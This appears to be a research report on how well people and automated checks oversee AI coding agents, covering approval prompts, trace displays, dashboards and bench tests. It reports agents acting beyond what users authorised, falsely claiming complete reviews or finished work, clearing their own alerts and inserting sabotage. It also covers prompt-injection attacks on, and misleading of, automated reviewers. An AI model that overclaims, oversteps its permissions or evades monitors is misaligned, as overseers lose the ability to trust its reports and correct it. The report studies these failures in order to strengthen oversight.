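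A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands like this; yes, and switch to automatic review; and no. Three of the four approve the command, and two of those also reduce future prompts.

The prompt does not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on instructions in a separate file. In one project it removes only the build files, while in another it also removes the source code and its history. The prompt would look the same in both, so even a careful overseer could not tell the two cases apart without opening that file.

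### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

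The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a second AI model, instead of a person, allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports the overlap between the testers' refusals and auto mode's blocks, and the other cells of this table come from subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
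|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught little that the automated check missed. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. If either the testers or the check could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, an improvement of less than one percentage point over the check alone.

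Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve them from the start. Fatigue also can't explain all the approvals, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

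### What an approval rate of 97% means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click through by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how often people refuse dangerous actions. Suppose 2 of 1,000 prompts concern dangerous actions. One overseer refuses both, plus 28 harmless commands that seem a poor way to do the job. Another refuses 30 prompts at random and will probably approve both dangerous ones. Both overseers have approved 97% of the prompts. A high approval rate also isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue, since OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

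People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In the survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky command. A plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, so the 39% may reflect disagreement more than closer attention.

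Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Telling overseers about past accidents is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

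Many users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any code written in a language such as Python, which lets the agent do almost anything without asking.

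Sessions without prompts lower the protection further. If a quarter of dangerous commands arise in such sessions, and people refuse 13.6% of the dangerous commands they do see a prompt for, they stop only about 10% overall.

### How far the experiment reaches

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have known little about the files' value. That probably made them more willing to approve. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, so they should have been more likely to refuse for both reasons. Anthropic does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

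Each tester saw only one fault, so the result doesn't show whether one person in seven reliably notices faults or everyone notices them a seventh of the time. Choosing overseers carefully could help an employer only in the first case.

Anthropic also gives no false-stop rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate how well they told dangerous commands from routine ones.

Anthropic published the results to explain its decision to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The company paid for the comparison and had built the check that performed better, though the counts may well be right.

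No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The most similar study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found a much higher refusal rate. In this preregistered study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 60% of the excessive ones. Their false-stop rate, the share of required actions they refused, was about 6%.

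Several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were faults, so participants saw one every few prompts, and the session took about 11 minutes. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Before the task, participants had answered questions about what they would want an assistant to do, which may have put them on guard.

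The refusal rate also depended on the type of fault. Only 12% of people refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 79% refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some people may have approved the call because they thought it was a good idea. A certifier could get almost any detection rate between 12% and 79% by choosing different faults.

### How good is the automated check?

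Anthropic's check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands, so neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a file can get an action approved. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

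The check's error rates depend heavily on the actions in the test.

| Measured by | Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Share missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Clearly dangerous commands in the tester experiment | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic | 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 70% | 32% |
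| Yang and colleagues | Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, in which Claude Code attempted 128 tasks where the goal was clear but the permitted targets were not. The 70% in the table covers only actions that reached the check. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, and agents sometimes did the same damage that way. When those edits are counted, 81% of the unauthorised actions went through. Ji and colleagues describe their tasks as a different workload from Anthropic's, so the results do not contradict the 17%.

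Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, later ran the same tasks on three products. The permission checks missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None of the three blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones, though the samples were small, with only 24 unauthorised actions for Claude Code.

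Most of the misses happened because the action broke a rule that the user had not stated. In one task the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and the agent chose some that belonged to a colleague. The benchmark counted this as unauthorised, but the user had never said that colleagues' files were off limits. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the three checks missed between 8% and 26% of the same 143 actions and also blocked fewer harmless ones. Stronger models did not reliably help.

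A person might do better than the check here. The employee in the storage example knows that signed contracts matter, even if nobody has written it down. But the experiment did not test this kind of knowledge, because the 1,053 testers were working on unfamiliar projects and faced commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted. The 89% and 13.6% figures may therefore not hold for errors that only an insider would recognise.

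### Replacing the prompt

The case for replacing the approval prompt depends on how people actually respond to it, rather than how a careful reviewer would. If they approve most dangerous commands and then turn the prompts off, a check that misses 11% or 17% is a large improvement. It also saves time. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with an automated reviewer than with manual approval. The reviewer caught 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task.

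Anthropic also reports data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, another AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if the same number of these harmful actions occur.

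Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its engineers wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its automated reviewer into approving commands. An automated check alone probably would not satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act for high-risk systems.

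The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode's check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with the permission checks off, so the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance and is little evidence of how well the check works. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

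### Keeping prompts for grave actions

A compromise is to ask the user rarely, and only when much is at stake. Codex already works partly this way. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent's requests to operate other applications on the computer still go to the user, even if the automated reviewer handles everything else. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they would like the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code.

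The decline from 17% to 5% suggests that people would check more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. But if 17% is the best that rested testers can do, fewer prompts will not fix the design. Yan's study also suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In a second group, an AI model handled 8 of the 18 actions and left the other 10 to participants, including all 7 excessive ones. These participants refused 54% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

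Someone also has to decide which actions are grave. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the excessive actions. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group instead of at random, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the result gives little support for leaving the choice to users. A provider's own list could also miss a command such as `make clean`, which does not look grave.

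### Redesigning the prompt

If a prompt hides what matters, a better one might make human approval more effective. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that prompts make clear what an action would do and whether it can be undone. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out the whole approach, and not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

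Wu and colleagues built a system that supplies the missing information by copying the agent's workspace, running the command with the network off, and listing what changed. An approver then decides whether to keep the result or restore the copy. They tested it on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where a hidden tool destroyed files in one task and was harmless in the other. With the list of changes, the approver blocked the command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and 1% of the harmless ones. Without the list, it blocked 62% of the harmless ones.

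The approver in these tests was an AI model, so whether people would improve as much is unknown. A list of effects would help the overseer in the storage case only if they read it, and Yan's participants approved 40% of the excessive actions even though the prompts described them plainly. This method also cannot undo an email or a payment, because these take effect outside the copied workspace.

Redesigning the prompt is still worth testing first on people, because it fixes a defect that overseers can't overcome by paying closer attention. A certifier could show half the overseers only the command and the other half the command and its effects, then use Wu and colleagues' paired tasks to measure how often each group catches dangerous actions and how often it stops safe ones.

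### Testing the person, the check or both

A certifier should choose its tests based on whether the user or an automated check makes the final decision. If an automated check can block an action and the user cannot overrule it, the certifier can measure the check's errors without recruiting participants. If an approval prompt is the only safeguard, the certifier needs to test it with people. Many products use both, and testing each separately does not show how well they work together.

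By Anthropic's figures, for example, the tester and the check would together stop 90% of the commands if either could block a command alone. If the check could only warn the tester, and testers answered as they did in the experiment, they would stop only the 137 commands (13%) that both caught. A warning would probably make people more careful, but in Yan's second group the model referred every excessive action to people, and they still approved 46% of them.

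Letting either one stop an action also means that more harmless actions are stopped. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught one additional dangerous command for every 175. If they also refused 6% of harmless actions, as Yan's participants did, they would interrupt 60 of every 1,000. A certifier should therefore test the combination in the form that customers use and report a single detection rate and a single false-stop rate for it. The test should include faults that break an unwritten rule the overseer knows, since these give a person the best chance of catching something the check misses.

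## Do action traces, plans and dashboards help people find an agent's mistakes?

An approval prompt covers one action, but some mistakes are visible only across the whole job. To find them, people need the agent's plan, its action trace or a dashboard. In published experiments, better displays have mostly helped people review faster. One carefully designed display did not help people find more errors than the standard trace did, and it made them more confident about the errors they missed.

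The studies are small, with between 8 and 36 participants each, and several recruited only employees of technology companies. Their percentages are therefore rough.

### What people miss in a standard trace

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser while a person oversees it. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check this agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

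In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at the recipe search and 10 of 12 at the savings calculation.

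In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Another saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a trace that listed three added items when the cart contained only two. Reading that trace more carefully would not have helped, because the trace itself was wrong.

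Most participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six recipes but thought that was probably good enough, so a certifier could not fairly count this as a missed error.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of the trace. The Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. The Citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification display listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It did not show the order of the steps.

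Participants judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The Specification display did best, but each display had its own set of tasks, so the errors in its tasks may have been easier to find. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

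Participants' explanations help explain why the Flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still contain a bad step. In the storage example, a flowchart reading "list files, find outdated ones, delete them" would look fine even if the agent had classed the signed contracts as outdated. A list of assumptions might include "files that nobody has opened for a year are outdated", which would give the employee a reason to check.

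Developers also judge an agent's work by its plan. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, several took the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One read the plan and the result but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading, but it misses any error the agent makes while carrying out a good plan.

### A faster display that found no more errors

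The third study tested a redesign built around the Specification display. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item opened the relevant text and screenshot in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard trace and four with the redesign. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

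The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with redesign − average with standard trace) ÷ standard deviation

J, a number slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. For example, participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the redesign and 271 with the standard trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If review times follow a normal curve, a g of −0.65 means a randomly chosen review with the redesign would be faster than one with the standard trace about 68% of the time.

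| Measure | Standard trace | Redesign | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Time for all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Confidence when missing an error (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Even the gain in speed is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for both time measures and for accuracy include zero. The interval for how confident people were when they missed an error starts just above zero, at 0.01.

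The accuracy figures combine judgements of right and wrong answers, but the published averages can be used to separate the two. With either display, participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%). The redesign's small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of 24 with the standard trace and none with the redesign, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

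The redesign also made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. With the standard trace, participants' average confidence was about the same when they found an error (3.5) as when they missed one (3.6). With the redesign, it was 4.2 when they found an error and 4.8 when they missed one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. They wrote the checklists by hand, but based them on the agent's account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. A product that generated its checklist from the agent's account would have the same flaw, and could add further mistakes.

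The 54% may be higher than it would be in everyday use, because participants could browse the web freely and many redid the task themselves to check the answer. Several said they would not put in that much effort for low-stakes tasks in daily life.

### Errors that pass the tests

People who oversee coding agents often look at test results instead of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers commonly took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people wrote good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

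Tests can miss serious errors, though. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how the agent of Lovable, an app-building service, wrote a reversed access check that admitted the people it should have blocked. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the mistake. More than 170 applications were published with it, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

*Looks Fine to Me* studied errors of this kind in a controlled experiment. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, one piece of code was correct, one failed a visible check, and one had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

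Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%). After seeing the results of their first three solutions, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round (51%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect (79%).

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers tracked how far participants got with each silent defect.

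| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages. The biggest drop was between checking something and checking a risk that mattered for the task. Many participants reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code. In the second round, participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they understood the evidence more often.

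This suggests an interface should help people decide what to check, perhaps by listing requirements that no test covers. The researchers propose something similar but have not tested it.

The detection rate also depended heavily on the person and the defect. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. An interface's score can therefore change with the choice of overseers and faults.

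Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Gaze, heart rate and time

If sensors could detect when an overseer was checking properly, a regulator could copy the driver monitoring rules for cars. *Looks Fine to Me* tested whether sensors can do this, using glasses that tracked participants' eyes and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing.

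The relationship between participants' eye movements and whether they fixed the silent defect was too uncertain to rely on after the researchers adjusted for how long each task took and when it came in the session. On average, participants' eyes settled on a new point 147 times a minute in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 167 times in tasks where they did not, but this comparison mixed people with different habits. Among the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rate was slightly higher in the successful task.

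None of the heart and breathing measures from the watch reliably separated successes from failures, or correct code from defective code. The glasses also recorded a pulse signal, but it was too noisy to use.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they caught it, they also went without typing for a larger share of the time (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An attention monitor that relies on regular clicks or keystrokes could therefore flag some of the most careful reviewers as absent.

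A minimum review time would still make a poor requirement. The 10.8 minutes include time spent correcting the defect after finding it, so some of the difference is a result of finding the defect rather than a cause. Overseers could also meet the requirement by waiting, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

Gaze is more useful to measure in a car than in agent review because regulators know roughly where a driver should look, even if looking there doesn't guarantee a good response. When someone reviews an agent's work, the right place to look depends on the error. It may be a line of code, a sentence in the instructions or a website the agent never opened.

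The study's gaze measures describe how people's eyes moved in general. A sensor that checked whether people had read the faulty line might do better, but a product that could identify that line could just point it out. For now, an eye tracker can show only whether the overseer is looking at the screen.

### Watching an agent work

In the studies of the Magentic-UI displays and the coding tasks, people looked for errors after the agent had finished. An overseer who watches the agent live has a chance to intervene before harm occurs.

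Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 mock websites that each had one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recordings of it beside a text panel showing its plan. They could pause the recording, let it continue to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed.

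On average across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing Operator. The rate rose for ten designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Each rate for a single design comes from only about 11 people.

Much of this improvement may be due to Operator. Without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations. It stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are the best test of what the overseer adds.

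| Manipulation | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Harmful default setting | 33% | 80% |
| Pressure to disclose data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40% | 25% |

People did much better with the first two but still missed most of the disguised information and unnecessary registrations. The study also couldn't measure how often people stopped the agent needlessly, because every website contained a manipulation. Tang and colleagues say participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which counted as a success here but would also stop a lot of harmless work in ordinary use.

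Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the plan and the recording, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons.

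Having an agent explain its actions would help people find mistakes only if the explanations were accurate. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that the agent's explanations were wrong about 10% of the time but still sounded confident.

An overseer who notices a problem during a run cannot always fix it, either. Another developer said that correcting an agent midway rarely put it back on track, so they usually stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. The researchers suspect that these developers seldom watched their agents live partly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly, so people who assign longer tasks might behave differently.

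### Several agents on one screen

Developers increasingly run several agents at once, which leaves less attention for each. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who worked this way, most of whom typically ran three sessions. The developers often missed questions from an agent and later found it had been waiting for an answer.

One person can't read everything that several coding agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an adult reads about 5. Three agents could therefore write roughly 20 to 25 times faster than one person can read.

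ParallelPilot is a dashboard meant to help developers manage several agents at once. It plans which tasks can run side by side, summarises each agent's progress, and highlights agents that need an answer or have finished. In an experiment, 16 developers worked on two small software projects, one with the dashboard and one with their usual kind of tools. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and had about one more agent running at the busiest point. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

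The experiment did not measure whether developers found errors or require them to review the code. Developers finished a task about every 3.7 minutes without the dashboard and every 2.2 minutes with it, and the extra speed could make errors harder to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who caught a silent defect spent nearly 11 minutes on a single task. The tasks were different, but a company that used the dashboard to run more agents would need to make sure that people still had time to check the results.

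*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard that shows each agent at its own desk in a cartoon office. Eight participants answered questions about finished traces, such as what files the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. They answered faster with the new display than with an existing one (90 seconds per question compared with 145) and more accurately (93% compared with 80%). Part of the accuracy gap comes from one participant who scored 50% with the existing display.

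These results are useful for anyone who needs to look something up. But participants viewed one trace at a time, and the researchers told them where to find the relevant information. An overseer looking for an unknown error does not have that help. Zhao and colleagues call for experiments in which people steer several agents in real time.

Warnings may do more to help people find errors. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. When an automated monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not given the alert much thought. If the two figures are comparable, the warning raised the detection rate from 6% to 44%. That would be a large benefit, but it would depend on how often the monitor raised false alarms in ordinary work.

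Evidence from dashboards in real operations is scarce. Long and colleagues mention a six-week deployment of three research agents, which overwhelmed users with information, and week-long deployments of another tool, which made reviewing easier. These results concern workload, and no published study appears to have measured what share of agents' errors people catch with a multi-agent dashboard in their everyday jobs.

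### What could count as a pass

The measured benefits of these displays are fairly narrow so far. Structured traces help people look up facts faster, and probably more accurately. Multi-agent dashboards help them get more work done, and linked checklists may shorten reviews. The evidence that any display helps people catch a larger share of an agent's mistakes is weaker. Lists of assumptions and explicit warnings are the most promising candidates, but lists of assumptions did not increase that share in the controlled Magentic-UI study, and warnings need testing for false alarms.

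A provider might prefer to submit evidence that users like its interface, since a survey is much cheaper than a trial. In the ParallelPilot study, 14 of 16 developers preferred the dashboard to their current setup, but that doesn't show how many errors they may have missed. Preferences can also conflict. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study ranked the original trace last overall, but those asked which display would best help them check the answer ranked it first.

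Overseers' confidence is an even worse test for certifying an interface, because a display full of reassuring ticks can raise it without helping anyone find an error. Confidence could still serve as a warning sign. If overseers are as confident when they miss an error as when they catch one, the interface isn't helping them judge when to look again.

Speed is harder to interpret, because the fastest way to review is to accept everything immediately. The redesigned Magentic-UI display seemed to save time without lowering the detection rate, which is a real benefit. But in both the coding experiment and the comparison of three summaries, error-finding was best where reviews took longest. A certifier should therefore compare review times only between interfaces that meet the required detection rate and stay within the allowed false-stop rate.

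## What can be tested without recruiting human overseers?

An examiner can check much of the interface without recruiting overseers, although only a trial with people can show whether overseers catch an agent's mistakes. On a test bench, the agent works with dummy files, accounts and payments while the examiner's own software records everything that changes. The table lists five properties to check, with invented results for the storage agent.

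| Property | Procedure | Measure | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compare the displayed actions with an independent log | Share of actions missing from the display | 2 of 400 missing, both deletions |
| Faithfulness | Compare the displayed text with what changed | Share of statements the log contradicts | 1 of 50: "Removed 40 drafts", but 3 were contracts |
| Stopping | Press stop at different moments and watch for further changes | Time from the press to the last change | 26 seconds |
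| Undo | Reverse each kind of action after longer and longer waits | Longest wait after which everything comes back | 7 days for files, never for emails |
| Independence | Try to alter the logs, alerts and stop control with each of the agent's tools | Number of attempts that succeed | 1 of 60: the agent could clear its own alerts |

The examiner can also replace the model with a script that gives chosen replies, such as a false report that a deletion failed. The test is then repeatable, and it covers errors that a real model might make only once in a thousand jobs.

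Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, used scripted replies to test a harness, the program that turns a model's replies into actions and shows the user what happened. The harness met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist, failed 14, and was not tested on the other 5. Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and scored the results alone, so the results show what kinds of faults such a test can find, but not how common they are.

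### Completeness

To check completeness, the examiner needs a log that the agent did not write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measure what an agent's final report leaves out:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

In 5,115 real sessions, coding agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Many of the omissions are harmless, since few users want a list of every file the agent opened. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so "ran all the tests" counts as one action even if it covers ten commands.

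A full action trace should do far better, but a high score doesn't rule out the most serious omissions. Only 0.3% of logged actions across the full collection of sessions matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A display could omit all of these and still show 99.7% of actions. An examiner should score irreversible actions separately and accept no omissions among them.

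Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its job, are another possible gap. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had to gather sub-agents' records separately for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* because coding products store them in different ways. The examiner's log should record effects as well as commands, because one command can delete hundreds of files.

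### Faithfulness

A display can show every action but describe some of them wrongly. To test an approval prompt, the examiner can run the command on a copy of the files, as Wu and colleagues did, and compare the result with the prompt's text. A test script could, for example, pair the description "Tidy temporary files" with a command that deletes the contracts. The interface passes if it names the affected files itself instead of relying on the agent's description. Joshi also recommends showing the harness's own warning before the agent's words, and displaying hidden characters as visible codes because they can disguise a command.

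Agents' summaries need a similar check. Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on 12 different models to review sets of files, then used the tool records to see which files had reached the model. They counted a file as read even if the agent had read only one line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). In 622 of those runs (80%), the agent either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The storage agent could similarly mislead its overseer by reporting that it had checked every folder for contracts when it had not.

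Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. An examiner with limited time should therefore check claims of success first. Users also encounter false claims in ordinary work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), agents misrepresenting their own actions made up 10.3% of the failures that users reported.

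Comparing free text with a log is hard to automate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hand-checked 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle and that an AI judge had assessed instead. The judge had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the hand check found unsupported, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

An examiner can check a statement like "Deleted 40 files" without a judge by counting the files. A provider could make its product easier to test by generating such statements from the log. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites similar advice to tie status reports to command traces, lists of changes and checks of the system's actual state.

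### Stopping

The stopping time runs from the button press to the last external effect, such as a deleted file or a sent email. Joshi's results show why the examiner has to measure these effects instead of relying on the screen.

| Test | What the harness reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stop pressed 4 seconds into a 30-second command | "Aborted before completion" | The command ran to the end (3 of 3 runs) |
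| Command with a 3-second time limit | "Timed out after 3s" | The command ran to the end and held up the agent for 45 seconds (1 run) |
| Harness killed outright 4 seconds into a 30-second command | Outcome unknown | The command ended with the harness (3 of 3 runs) |

In the first test, the command kept running for about 26 seconds after the screen showed it as ended. An overseer who relied on the screen would have had no reason to try another way of stopping it. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that the agent's tools had started were still running a second after the harness closed. Joshi did not measure how much longer they ran.

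The examiner should press stop while the model is writing, while a command is running, while an approval prompt is open, and while sub-agents are working. Clicking "allow" after the stop on a prompt that was already open should do nothing. The examiner can also restart the product to see whether the agent resumes the job by itself, and move the test clock forward to see whether queued jobs or tasks scheduled for the next day still run.

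Some failures depend on split-second timing, so Joshi recommends repeating the most sensitive stops 30 times. But a stop that fails 5% of the time would still pass all 30 trials about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). The examiner would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. A computer can run that many trials overnight, whereas a car regulator can usually do only two or three track runs.

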